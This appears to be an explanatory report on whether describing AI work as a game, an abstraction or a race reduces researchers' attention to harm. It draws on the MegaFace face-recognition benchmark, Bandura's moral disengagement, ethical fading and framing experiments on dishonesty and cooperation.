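# How AI researchers' framing of their own work affects attention to its harms

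## What does it mean to frame technical work, and how is attention to harm measured?

A frame is the description through which a person understands a task. It makes some features of the task easy to notice and remember, and leaves others in the background. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) can frame the same project as a puzzle, a piece of mathematics, a race against another laboratory or something done to people, and all four descriptions may be accurate. Psychologists, communication scholars and specialists in engineering education have studied whether such descriptions change what people notice. This report focuses on attention to harm, which means noticing, without being prompted, that one's work could hurt someone.

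### Frames and what they leave out

The usual definition of framing comes from research on political news. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selection and salience, meaning that a speaker picks out some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. What the speaker leaves out matters as much, because audiences seldom supply it themselves.

Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72% chose the certain option. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that the certain option became "400 people will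 die", and only 22% chose it. The framing changed people's choices, but the experiment did not test whether a frame can keep people from noticing a harm, because both versions told participants that lives were at stake.

This report considers three ways of framing technical work. In a game frame, researchers treat the work as play, with points, levels, rankings or puzzles to beat. In an abstraction frame, they describe the work by its formal structure (the data, the objective, the score) and leave out the people and the setting it will affect. In a competition frame, they treat the work as a contest against other people, labs or countries. The game and competition frames overlap a good deal, but only the competition frame requires an opponent, since a person can enjoy beating a puzzle alone.

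### One face-recognition project, described four ways

Suppose a team is training software that takes a photograph of a face and searches a large collection of named photographs for the same person. The team might describe the project in any of these ways.

| Description | What becomes salient | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| A leaderboard challenge: get the top score on a public test of a million faces | The score, the current record, tricks that add a point | Whose faces make up the test |
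| A classification problem: give each image the correct label | The data, the method, the error rate | That a label is somebody's name, and that some errors cost more than others |
| A race: beat the rival lab's system | The rival's results, time, resources | Whether either lab should release the software |
| A tool: put a name to any person in a crowd | The person in the crowd, the operator, consent, mistaken matches | The technical difficulty, and harmless uses such as sorting a family album |

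*The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015) is an example of researchers writing in these ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems, and the paper introduced one for face recognition as a "challenge" at "planetary scale". The test hides the target face among up to a million others, which the benchmark's creators call "distractors" and whose only role in the test is to make the search harder. The distractors are people whose faces the creators extracted from photographs on the website Flickr, according to *MegaFace* (2015), an earlier paper on the same project.

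The earlier paper also treats face recognition somewhat like a race. It reports that performance fell by 70% for most algorithms at this scale, while Google's FaceNet still identified 75% of faces. Two years later, in *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition*, Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017) asked whether training data were the "secret weapon" of the better systems. They released 4.7 million photographs of 672,000 people so that every team could train on the same material. The title invokes the moral idea of fairness, but the fairness is between teams, and the people in the photographs serve as training material.

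Described as a classification problem, the project comes down to a short formula. Take n test photographs, write xᵢ for a photograph and yᵢ for the identity of the person in it, and look for a function f that makes the error rate as low as possible:

error rate = (number of photographs for which f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

In a test of n cases, every mistake adds 1/n to the error rate, whether the software has mislabelled a guest in a wedding album or matched a bystander to a wanted man.

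This kind of abstraction is common in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. For *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues closely read 100 papers and 100 patents and found that about nine in ten involved extracting data about humans. Yet some of the papers explicitly defined "objects" to include human body parts. One paper on classifying objects never mentioned people in its text, but small print in its first figure listed "person" and "person sitting" among the objects.

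The same numbers look different when the project is described as a tool. A 75% identification rate means that the system fails to find the right person in a quarter of searches. If the operator always acts on the best match, each of those failures leads to a stranger. This description also leaves things out, since somebody who has only heard about the crowd may never think of the family album. Both descriptions are partial, but this one includes the people who could get hurt.

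A computer scientist can write "object" out of habit while thinking hard about pedestrians, so wording alone does not show how much attention a writer pays to harm. Myra Cheng, who worked on the surveillance study, argued in an interview for 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that calling people objects makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences. This hypothesis may well be right, but a collection of papers and patents cannot test it. Entman warned more generally that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it has influenced anyone who reads it.

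### Noticing as a step of its own

In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest divided moral action into four components: noticing, judging, intending and acting. For example, an engineer on a face-recognition team might notice that a stalker could use the software to learn a stranger's name. The engineer then judges that releasing it without restrictions would be wrong, decides to put that judgment ahead of the launch date, and raises the problem, persisting when a manager objects. If any of these steps fails, the visible result is the same, and the software is released without restrictions.

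Rest called the noticing step moral sensitivity. In *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, Jordan (2007) reviewed how psychologists measure it and pointed out that most research had studied moral judgment instead, although differences in judgment account for only about 10–15% of the variation in moral behaviour. Rest and his colleagues cautioned that although noticing comes first logically, the four components influence one another and follow no fixed order in time. An engineer who has already decided to ship a product, for example, may stop looking for problems.

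Jordan opens with a recall coordinator at Ford in the 1970s who reviewed evidence that the Pinto caught fire when hit from behind, including photographs of a burnt-out car in which several people had died. The coordinator voted against a recall, and later wrote that a concern for human life once strong enough to prevent sleep had become "fairly removed" on the job. Jordan uses the story to show what can happen when people fail to recognise a threat to others. But it is hard to tell whether that is what happened here, because the coordinator had seen the photographs and so had in one sense noticed the threat, and because the account is a memory written down years later.

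Researchers define ethical sensitivity differently. Some count only recognition of a moral issue, while others also require an emotional response, or require that the person give the issue some weight. *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* (2024), an interview study, starts from a definition of the last kind and notes that the subject had received little to no attention in robotics. Here, attention to harm means recognition alone, so it includes researchers who notice a danger but don't care about it.

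### Measuring it without giving the answer away

Asking people "Do you see an ethical problem here?" prompts them to look for one, so their answers don't show whether they would have noticed it on their own. Jordan bases this argument on the psychologist Darcia Narvaez's division of moral sensitivity into perceiving that a situation is a moral one and then interpreting it. A test that announces its moral purpose does the first step for people, so it mainly measures the second. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a study of group ethics training for technology design, a participant described this effect: "Just having the chance to discuss ethics makes me more aware of ethical issues." Announcing the purpose is reasonable when testing whether dentists know their professional code, but not when testing whether a programmer would think, unprompted, of the people in the crowd.

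Researchers have used four main kinds of measure, and these differ in how well they avoid the problem.

Free-text answers are the most direct measure of attention to harm. In a test for science students, Henriikka Clarkeburn described a proposal to modify animals genetically for medical research and asked for three issues to discuss before a decision. Scorers then looked for ethical issues among the answers. Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues adapted this approach to technology in *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (2025). Students imagined developing a product, such as facial recognition software, and wrote down which factors they would consider. The first two scenarios contained no ethical cues, and the openly ethical questions came only after students had answered everything else about them. This design prompts students to think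 about ethics about as little as a questionnaire can. The scoring is cruder. The researchers counted terms referring to ethics, morals, justice, fairness, equality, bias or racism, so a student who wrote "the police could arrest the wrong person" would apparently score nothing.

Rating scales are quicker and easier to compare. Foster-Hanson and colleagues also asked students to rate three statements from the management researcher Scott Reynolds, such as "There are very important ethical aspects to this situation", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). But the word "ethical" may itself have prompted students to think about ethics. Their ratings averaged 5.35 even for scenarios that mentioned no ethical concern, against 5.62 for those that spelled one out, though they may have noticed the problems unaided. Answers to the three statements also didn't agree closely enough to be combined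 into one score. Their alpha, a measure of this agreement, was 0.55, below the researchers' minimum of 0.7.

Interviews allow follow-up questions, and a careful interviewer can hide the purpose of the study. Jordan describes a study in which 111 television viewers watched a report on a hit-and-run accident and then answered questions, thinking they were giving their opinions about TV news. On average they mentioned only 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues that the researchers had identified, and fewer than 2 of the 6 groups of people affected, even though the subject was far easier to grasp than machine learning. But interviews take a lot of work, and people talking about their own jobs have reasons to present themselves well.

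The remaining option is to observe whether a researcher raises a concern, changes a design, turns down a project or writes about risks in a paper. This shows what researchers actually do, but behaviour comes last in Rest's sequence. Silence is also ambiguous, because a researcher may say nothing either because they never noticed a harm or because they noticed it and feared losing a promotion. A good study would therefore also use an earlier, unprompted record of what researchers had in mind.

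All these measures are noisy. Only four of the instruments in Jordan's review had evidence on whether people score similarly when they take the test twice, and only two of those showed adequate consistency. A weak result may therefore reflect a weak effect or a poor instrument.

### Reading the numbers

An effect size measures how big a difference is, not how sure we can be that it exists. The most common, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from their average. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher group outscores 58% of the lower group when d is 0.2, and 79% when it is 0.8. After the training in *Ethics Training Agents*, awareness of ethical issues rose with an effect size of 1.43, which is very large.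 This figure compares the same people before and after a session spent discussing ethics, so it is evidence about people who are thinking about ethics.

Skill at judging is evidently a poor guide to whether somebody notices. In a study of dental students that Jordan reviews, the correlation (r) between noticing and judging was 0.51 among first-year students and 0.24 among third-year students. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures move together. Its square gives the share of variation they have in common, which was about 26% for the first-year students and 6% for the third-year students. The third-year correlation was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

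Meta-analysis combines the effect sizes from many studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise studies. This reduces random error but does not correct flaws that the studies share, and it will overstate an effect if researchers tend not to publish null results.

### Other explanations for a link

If a survey found that researchers who talk about their work as a game notice less harm, the way they talk would not necessarily be the cause.

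Incentives could produce both technical framing and inattention to harm. A lab that promotes people for benchmark scores gives them a reason to talk about scores and no reason to look for harms. Kalluri and colleagues say that in computer vision, people who can understand the papers are neither used to spelling out surveillance uses nor rewarded for it. If incentives are the only cause, a lab that changes its vocabulary but keeps its promotion criteria will not increase attention to harm.

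People who love puzzles may also choose fields full of them, and may have thought less about distant consequences to begin with. Foster-Hanson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their comparison, since the students had chosen to take an ethics course at Princeton and then to join the study.

A researcher may also adopt the game frame only after noticing a harm. For example, a researcher who learns that the software has led to a wrongful arrest can use "I only worked on the benchmark" as an excuse. That would be a case of moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for switching off self-condemnation. If the frame had kept the researcher from noticing the harm in the first place, that would be closer to what other psychologists call ethical fading.

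An experiment can address all of these problems by randomly assigning descriptions before participants know of any harm. Rewards are then the same for everyone, tastes even out between the groups, and awareness of harm can't have influenced the frame. But the setting is less realistic, because reading a paragraph for a few minutes is very different from spending five years in a lab. Surveys and interviews with working researchers are more realistic but less able to rule out these problems, so the case for a framing effect needs both kinds of evidence.

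Describing an issue in moral language may not make people more likely to notice its ethical side. In an early experiment in 2000, Butterfield, Treviño and Weaver gave workplace scenarios to 291 professionals who gathered intelligence on business competitors, and described the issue in either moral or neutral language. Jordan reports that the moral language had no significant effect on how many participants listed an ethical or legal issue. Jordan suspects, plausibly, that a few words such as "integrity" and "misrepresentation" were too weak to establish a frame. It is harder to explain why more competitive settings were associated with more moral awareness, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted.

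## How do people stop noticing the harm their work contributes to?

Psychologists have offered two main explanations of how decent people come to do harmful work with a clear conscience. Albert Bandura argues that they know about the harm but find a way not to blame themselves for it. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, who study business ethics, argue that the moral side of the decision never came to mind. An engineer who has excused a harm may therefore need a colleague to challenge the excuse, while one who never noticed it needs somebody to point it out.

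### Bandura's theory of moral disengagement

In Bandura's theory, people ordinarily restrain themselves using moral standards they formed while growing up, from instruction, other people's reactions and example. They monitor what they do, judge it against those standards and the circumstances, and approve of or condemn themselves accordingly. He called these reactions self-sanctions. They work mostly in advance, so an engineer who expects to feel ashamed of helping a stalker turns the job down.

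Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) stress in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* that self-sanctions operate only when something activates them. A person can therefore hold the same standards all day but apply them at home and not at work. Bandura described eight ways people keep self-condemnation from starting, by changing how they see the conduct, their own part in it, its outcome or its victims. The example sentences about AI work in the last column are invented.

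| Acts on | Mechanism | What the person does | Invented illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose | "This camera network will find missing children." |
| Conduct | Euphemistic labelling | Gives it a harmless name | "It's not surveillance, it's visitor analytics." |
| Conduct | Advantageous comparison | Sets it beside something worse | "At least we don't make weapons." |
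| Agency | Displacement of responsibility | Attributes it to pressure or orders from others | "The product team set the launch date." |
| Agency | Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads it across a group | "Forty people built this, and I only tuned the loss function." |
| Outcome | Disregarding or distorting consequences | Ignores, plays down or disputes the harm | "Nobody ever got arrested by a benchmark." |
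| Victim | Dehumanisation | Stops seeing those affected as people with feelings | "Those are just edge cases." |
| Victim | Attribution of blame | Holds them responsible for what happens to them | "They shouldn't have posted their photos." |

Bandura and colleagues say the most effective approach is to change how one sees the conduct, because this can replace guilt with pride. An engineer who blames the product team for a camera network may stop feeling bad about it, but one who believes the network rescues children can feel proud of it. Diffusion of responsibility clearly fits AI development, where teams divide a system into parts that seem harmless individually.

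Disregarding consequences comes closest to a failure of attention. Bandura and colleagues cite experiments from the early 1960s by the psychologists Brock and Buss, in which people who harmed others readily recalled information about the benefits of their behaviour but remembered less about its harms. If that holds more widely, someone who starts by excusing the harm may end up hardly thinking about it.

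### What the experiments show

In 1975 Bandura, Underwood and Fromson tested two of the mechanisms by giving otherwise considerate people the power to punish others. Some participants were personally responsible for the punishment, while others shared responsibility with a group. The experimenters also described the people being punished in either humanising or dehumanising terms.

Participants punished more harshly when they shared responsibility, and they treated dehumanised people much more harshly than humanised ones. When they were personally responsible and the recipients seemed human, they refused to behave cruelly even under strong pressure. They gave moral justifications for punishing dehumanised people, but condemned the punishment of humanised people on moral grounds.

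Bandura and colleagues report that, in another experiment from the same year by the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues, people behaved much more aggressively when the experimenters gave assault a sanitised name than when they called it aggression.

These randomised experiments are good evidence that such conditions make people more willing to hurt others, but weaker evidence about why, because researchers at the time had no measure of moral disengagement. Bandura and colleagues acknowledge that its role was "presumed rather than assessed". The experiments also do not show that people overlooked harm, because a participant who sets a punishment knows that somebody will receive it, whereas a researcher who releases a dataset has no such person in front of them.

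Webber (2014) tried to close the first of these gaps in a doctoral thesis. Webber gave participants a task that involved killing insects and varied how human the insects seemed. Participants killed more of the dehumanised insects and felt less guilty about it, which fits Bandura's explanation. It would take another experiment to show that the same happens when the victims are human and far away.

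### Measuring disengagement with a questionnaire

Bandura and colleagues built a questionnaire to study disengagement outside the laboratory. They wrote a large pool of statements, tested them on 815 pupils, rewrote the ambiguous ones and dropped those that didn't fit the rest. The final version has 32 statements, four for each mechanism. They include the euphemism that taking a bicycle without permission is "just 'borrowing it'" and the distortion that "insults among children do not hurt anyone". Respondents rate their agreement on a three-point scale, and the total is their score.

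The researchers gave a questionnaire on the eight mechanisms to 799 children aged 10 to 15 in a town near Rome. The answers were reasonably consistent, with an alpha of 0.82. But when they looked for groups of statements that children answered alike, the researchers found one general tendency instead of eight, and it explained only 16% of the variation in answers. The mechanisms are therefore better understood as a list of things people do than as eight separate traits.

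The mechanisms also differed in how strongly they correlated with delinquency: 0.42 for the three that change how people see their conduct, 0.39 for the two that change how they see their victims, 0.21 for distorting consequences, and 0.19 for those that obscure responsibility. Applying this ranking to AI labs would be risky, because schoolchildren mostly hurt people they can see and usually act alone or in small groups, whereas an excuse like "I only tuned the loss function" depends on work being divided across a large organisation.

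Studies of adults at work often use a shorter scale that Moore and colleagues published in 2012. Its eight statements cover all the mechanisms, and respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Perceived overall injustice and organizational deviance* quotes one of them, which is that people can't be blamed for doing something "technically wrong" if all their friends do the same.

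Few people agree with statements like that. In *The role of propensity to moral disengagement*, Ramos-Villagrasa, Fernández-del-Río and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to 405 employees of various organisations. The average total was 16 on a range of 8 to 56, or about 2 out of 7 per statement. So the scale mainly separates people who reject excuses firmly from people who reject them a little less firmly.

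The statements also concern excuses in general, not the respondent's own work. Ramos-Villagrasa and colleagues distinguish a lasting propensity to disengage from disengaging on a particular occasion, and they report that earlier researchers often failed to say which they had studied. A frame might lead a scrupulous person to excuse one project, and a questionnaire about general propensities would probably not detect this.

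### Disengagement and misconduct at work

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences* (Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of research on working adults. It found that employees who morally disengage more also commit more misconduct, do less to help colleagues and the organisation, and perform their tasks less well. Moral disengagement still helped to predict behaviour after accounting for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, so it is not just another name for those traits.

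Ogunfowora and colleagues found that moral disengagement was about as strongly related to misconduct when studies measured a general propensity as when they measured disengagement in a specific situation. They also found that euphemistic labelling was more strongly related to misconduct than moral justification or diffusion of responsibility. But few studies had measured the mechanisms separately, and the researchers call their finding about euphemistic labelling preliminary. Euphemistic labelling is the mechanism most like framing, since it consists of choosing a description.

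*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Disengagement and Cyberbullying* (Zhao, 2021) reports an average correlation of 0.34 between the two across 38 studies with 38,425 participants, which means they share about 12% of their variation. That is a substantial link for a psychological questionnaire, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained, and online bullying is very different from model training.

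Much of the misconduct in workplace studies is also unlike the harm that might come from AI research. Typical examples are theft, absence and deliberately slow work, and the victim is usually the employer. Unethical pro-organisational behaviour, meaning wrongdoing meant to benefit the employer, is a closer match. *Exploring the Antecedents of Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior (UPB)* (Luan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lists moral disengagement among its antecedents, using data from 67 samples and 20,957 people.

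A larger and newer synthesis, *A Meta-Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro-Organisational Behaviour* (2026), covers 410 studies and 140,808 people. It found that employees did more wrong on their organisation's behalf both when they felt drawn to it and when it put them under stress. Moral disengagement helped explain this among employees under stress, while identification with the organisation helped explain it among those who felt drawn to it. AI labs tend to recruit people who believe in the mission, and for them identification with the lab may matter at least as much as moral disengagement.

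Harm may also come from an organisation whose members would each score low on the questionnaire. *The suspension of morality in organisations* (Fida, 2024) treats disengagement as something that members of an organisation can do together. One of its examples is Facebook, which agreed in 2022 to pay $90 million to settle a lawsuit over tracking users after they had logged out. Each employee involved needed to excuse only their own part in the tracking.

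### Does the excuse come before the act?

Most of this evidence comes from asking employees about their attitudes and their own misconduct, often in the same questionnaire. *The Big Five, Dark Personality, Moral Disengagement and Counterproductive Behavior at Work* (Navas, París and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can inflate correlations, because people tend to use similar rating scales in similar ways. Employees may also hide misconduct for fear of punishment.

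Bandura and colleagues could partly check for this problem because they also asked the children's mothers, teachers and classmates. Among the older pupils, disengagement correlated at 0.45 with the delinquency children reported themselves (20% shared variation) and at 0.27 with the delinquency their mothers reported (7%). Mothers don't see everything, so 0.27 may be too low, but the gap suggests that research based only on self-reports overstates the relationship.

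Navas and colleagues tried another solution by studying 118 people convicted of economic crimes, who no longer had much to hide. Disengagement was associated with misconduct at work in this group too. However, a conviction gives people a strong motive to justify their actions afterwards, so we can't tell from the study what they were thinking when they committed the crime.

Nearly all the research on workers has the same problem, because a survey taken at one point in time can't show whether an employee found the excuse before or after the misconduct.

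There is some evidence that misconduct and moral disengagement reinforce each other. In *Withstanding moral disengagement*, a study of how misconduct becomes routine, earlier misconduct led to more disengagement, which then led to more misconduct. The effect of misconduct on disengagement was weaker among people who felt able to question their own past conduct. If AI researchers behave similarly, excuses might do more to keep a harmful project going than to start it.

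In the meta-analysis by Ogunfowora and colleagues, lower moral awareness, less stringent moral judgment and less anticipated guilt all helped to explain the link between disengagement and misconduct. So disengagement appears to go with noticing less, which makes Bandura's theory less distinct from ethical fading than it seems. But people who disengaged more also felt more guilt and shame after misconduct. Their excuses may stop working after a while, or guilt may lead them to look for excuses.

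### Ethical fading

Tenbrunsel and Messick call their explanation ethical fading. For example, a manager deciding how long to keep the face photographs that a system collects might treat the decision as a question about storage, compare prices and settle on ten years. The manager would feel no guilt, and so would not need any of Bandura's mechanisms for deflecting it. If someone asked about the people in the photographs, the manager might be sincerely surprised.

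It is harder to show that someone in a real case failed to notice an ethical problem. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with a device to cheat emissions tests, and its chief executive later described the affair as a technical problem. When a National Public Radio interviewer suggested that it was an ethical one, he replied, "I cannot understand why you say that." *It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2021) uses this case to show how people can fail to consider ethics. His reply could equally have been an excuse, since the company faced billions of dollars in penalties and he had a strong reason to call the problem technical.

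In a 1999 study, Tenbrunsel and Messick gave participants a scenario about limiting an industry's toxic emissions and asked what kind of decision it was. The options included legal, environmental and personal, but 96% chose either "business" or "ethical". Those who called it ethical cooperated more. But participants picked their own labels, and people who care about the environment may both choose "ethical" and cooperate. Rees and colleagues therefore assigned the frames at random.

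They recruited 219 participants online for their first experiment. Some watched a one-minute commercial about productivity at work, and others watched one from the same company in which a woman used technology to help children communicate. A third group watched a commercial about smartphones in social settings, and a fourth saw no commercial. All of the participants then imagined dividing $87 with a stranger who knew only that the sum was between $5 and $90. They decided how much to give and what to tell the stranger about the size of the sum, so they could lie.

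Participants who had seen the business commercial misstated the sum by an average of $15.25, compared with $5.76 for those who had seen the ethical one, an effect size (d) of about 0.4. The average was $16.09 for people who had seen no commercial and $19.25 for those who had seen the one about smartphones, and neither figure differed significantly from the business group's. So the ethical frame made people more honest, but the business frame did not make them more dishonest.

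Rees and colleagues suggest that most people use a business frame by default. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the business commercial had no effect and the film about helping children made people behave better than usual. If so, removing technical or commercial language from AI research would achieve little unless something else made researchers think about people.

### Three ways of thinking, and what reversed the effect

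The second experiment examined how students thought between seeing a picture and acting. They looked at a picture of money, the Ten Commandments or a fish, and then played the same game. Afterwards they rated how much they had calculated their own costs and benefits, how much they had considered the other person, and how abstractly they had thought. "Abstractly" here means thinking about why one is doing something, not describing people as data points.

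Students who had seen the money calculated more, considered the other person less and thought less abstractly than those who had seen the Ten Commandments. They also misstated the sum by about $9 more, but this difference was not statistically significant. Calculation and concern for the other person explained part of the link between frame and lying, but abstract thinking did not reliably explain it. The pictures of money and the fish again produced similar results.

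The students described their thinking after they had decided whether to lie, so those who had lied may have presented the decision as a calculation because that sounded better. Rees and colleagues dealt with this possibility in three further experiments by telling participants how to think before the game. Each participant first wrote about how to make either a business decision or an ethical one. The table gives the average misstatement.

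| Experiment | Instruction before the game | Business frame | Ethical frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits (137 people) | None | $21.89 | $5.45 |
| | Weigh your own costs and benefits | $16.29 | $22.88 |
| Concern for others (151 people) | Write how your decision affects you | $26.15 | $6.42 |
| | Write how it affects you and the recipient | $12.85 | $10.46 |
| Abstract thinking (210 people) | Describe next Monday | $18.75 | $12.05 |
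| | Describe a Monday two years from now | $7.77 | $14.69 |

Asking people to weigh their own costs and benefits eliminated the advantage of the ethical frame. In the business frame, writing about the recipient cut the misstatement by half, and describing a distant Monday cut it by more than half. The result about the recipient is the most useful here because participants already knew another person was in the game, yet writing a few sentences about that person still made a difference.

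Overall, the evidence is suggestive but not strong. No real money was at stake, and participants who had just written about ethical decisions could probably guess what the researchers hoped to see. Most of the important results only just reached statistical significance (the conventional threshold is p < 0.05, and the p-values were 0.03 for the first experiment and 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 for the last three). Rees and colleagues also mention earlier studies they ran but left out of the paper, so the published results may not be the full set.

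They also did not measure ethical fading directly. A participant who reports $60 instead of $87 knows that the number is false. The frame may have changed how much that mattered to them or whether they thought of it as cheating, but nobody asked participants before the game what they noticed about the situation. A test of fading would need an unprompted measure of what participants notice and a harm they could miss.

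### A frame that made no difference

Other framing experiments give reason for caution. In *Framing effects and social context as determinants of dishonest behavior*, Leisge, Welsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more to avoid a loss than to obtain an equal gain, the kind of framing Kahneman and Tversky studied with their disease problem. The 238 participants looked for differences between pictures under both framings, so the researchers could compare each person's behavior across the two.

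The framing had no significant effect on cheating. The study was large enough that it would very probably have detected a medium-sized effect, which the researchers estimated would take about 60 people. Leisge and colleagues review earlier experiments with conflicting results. In several, people cheated more to avoid losses, in others they did not, and in one they broke the rules more when they stood to gain.

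This doesn't contradict Rees and colleagues, because describing a payment as a gain or a loss changes how attractive the payment is but not the moral side of cheating. It does mean that changing a description won't automatically change how honestly people behave, and that a single positive experiment on framing deserves some suspicion.

Participants in the same study cheated more online than in person. Leisge and colleagues attribute this to anonymity and social distance, which would fit Bandura's emphasis on personal responsibility. But they recruited the two groups separately, and 71% of the online group were women, compared with half of the in-person group. Differences between the groups could explain some of the result.

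### Telling a reason from an excuse

Researchers who apply Bandura's theory risk mistaking a good reason for an excuse. The children's questionnaire has this flaw to some extent. Children score higher on disengagement if they agree that it is all right to fight to protect friends, or that it is unfair to blame somebody who had only a small part in harm done by a group. Many judges and moral philosophers would accept both statements, within limits.

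Probably the most important example in AI is the argument that if a responsible lab doesn't build a system, someone worse will. This argument looks like advantageous comparison, but it may also be true. Even if it is, it supports building the system only under a further condition, which a little algebra shows.

Write H for the harm that the lab's own system would do and R for the harm that the rival's would do. Let p be the probability that the rival builds its system if the lab holds back, and q the probability that the rival builds it even if the lab goes ahead. Leaving benefits aside and assuming that the harms simply add up, the expected harm is p × R if the lab holds back and H + q × R if it doesn't. Building therefore reduces harm only if

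H < (p − q) × R

Suppose the rival's system would do 100 units of harm and the lab's own 40, and the rival is 90% likely to build if the lab holds back. If the lab's entry would cut that chance to 30%, it would prevent 60 units of expected harm and add 40, so building the system reduces harm. If it would cut the chance only to 80%, it would prevent just 10 units, and there would probably be two harmful systems instead of one. "Someone worse would build it" is equally true in both cases, but building reduces harm only if the lab's project is likely enough to stop them.

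So one can judge the argument on its merits, without studying anyone's psychology. Whether it serves as an excuse for a particular person is a separate question, since people can make excuses with sound arguments and sincerely believe bad ones. Three kinds of evidence would help answer that question.

The easiest evidence to collect is a dated record, which can show whether a team wrote down the argument about the rival early enough for it to have influenced the decision to build, or only after a journalist had called.

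The team can also say beforehand what would change its mind. By the argument above, the project is no longer justified if the rival gives up, or if it becomes clear that the rival will release its system regardless. If the team then carries on for a new reason, it probably wasn't relying on the original argument.

Finally, people who believe the argument should try to keep the harm small. A lab that builds face recognition to prevent a worse version should want restrictions on who can use it, and should be willing to lose some customers over them. The lab therefore has to keep thinking about the harm, which it could stop doing if the argument were only an excuse.

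Researchers could test this by recruiting engineers who justify a project by pointing to a rival, giving a random half credible news that the rival has dropped out, and asking everyone whether the project should go ahead. If the rival was their reason, support should fall in the group that received the news. If support hardly changes, the engineers either had other reasons all along or were using the rival as an excuse, and researchers would need to ask about those other reasons to tell which.

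None of these checks would catch ethical fading, because they all depend on someone having made an argument. The manager who thought only about storage costs made no argument that others could date, test or hold the manager to.

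## Does treating work as a game reduce attention to harm?

The storage manager lost sight of the people in the photographs by treating the decision as a question of cost. Treating work as a game might have the same effect, but the phrase can mean several things. Suppose a lab asks its staff to look for weaknesses in face-recognition software. The lab could call the search a game, which changes only the description. It could award points for every stranger a tester identifies and post a ranking, which gives the testers something to gain. Or it could tell them that the search is only an exercise because a computer generated all the faces, which changes whether they think anyone could get hurt.

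Researchers have evidence on all of these, though most of it comes from outside AI and little of it measures whether people notice harm.

### Changing the name

The psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published the best-known experiment on how a game's name affects play in 2004. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. They called it the Wall Street Game for some players and the Community Game for others, and kept the rules the same. In the first round, about a third of players cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two-thirds in the Community Game.

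People who knew the players had predicted what each would do, but they greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. The players they had expected to cooperate did so no more often than the rest. The results were similar for American college students and Israeli pilots.

That is a large effect for a name. But the researchers called the task a game in both versions, so they showed that it matters which game people think they are playing, not that people behave worse when they think of something as a game.

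The name may also have worked by changing what players expected of each other, without changing how much they cared. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the betrayed player gets 0. Imagine a player who dislikes betrayal enough to value that 5 at only 2. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3p to this player and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Cooperating is better when

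3p > 1 + p, which means p > 1/2

A name that raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 will make this player cooperate, although the player's conscience is exactly what it was before.

Several later experiments support this explanation. In 2012 the economist Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found more cooperation in a Community Game than in a Stock Market Game, but the difference vanished when only one player controlled the outcome or when the players moved one after the other. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more under the Wall Street name than under the Community name, and this difference disappeared once the researchers took players' expectations into account. The names evidently don't have a fixed moral effect. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports mixed framing effects and finds that people's preferences and expectations both helped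 predict their contributions.

In a dictator game, one person divides some money and the other has to accept the result, so expectations about the other's response play no part. Anna Dreber and colleagues ran three large dictator game experiments and found in 2013 that social labels made no difference to how people divided the money.

Words that describe the choice itself can matter more, as Capraro and Vanzo (2019) found in *The power of moral words*. They had 567 people online choose between keeping 50 cents and letting a stranger have it. When the instructions described keeping the money as stealing, 29.5% let the stranger have it, compared with 5.0% when the instructions described giving it away as "boosting" the stranger. "Steal" produced more generosity than any of the other five words, but most of the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance. Another 221 people rated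 how right or wrong each option sounded, and their ratings matched the pattern of generosity.

Instructions can also change whose money people think they are handling. In the classroom experiment in *Mine, Ours or Yours?*, students gave away an average of 52% of the money when the instructions led them to see the task as dividing a sum, and 35% when they saw it as a test of generosity.

So the words that made a difference described what one person was doing to another, or who was entitled to what. If AI work is similar, whether anyone calls a project "identifying strangers" may matter more than whether the team calls it a game. But every participant in the dictator games knew that the other person could end up with less, so the experiments measure how people act when they know this, not whether they notice it.

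### Points, badges and rankings

Gamification means adding game features, such as points, badges and leaderboards, to other activities. Tae Wan Kim, who teaches ethics at Carnegie Mellon's business school, argues in *When Work Becomes a Game* (2026) that it can damage work morally even when the results improve. *Study Finds That Workplace Gamification Erodes Employee Moral Agency*, Miller's university summary of the article, says Kim is worried about where workers direct their attention.

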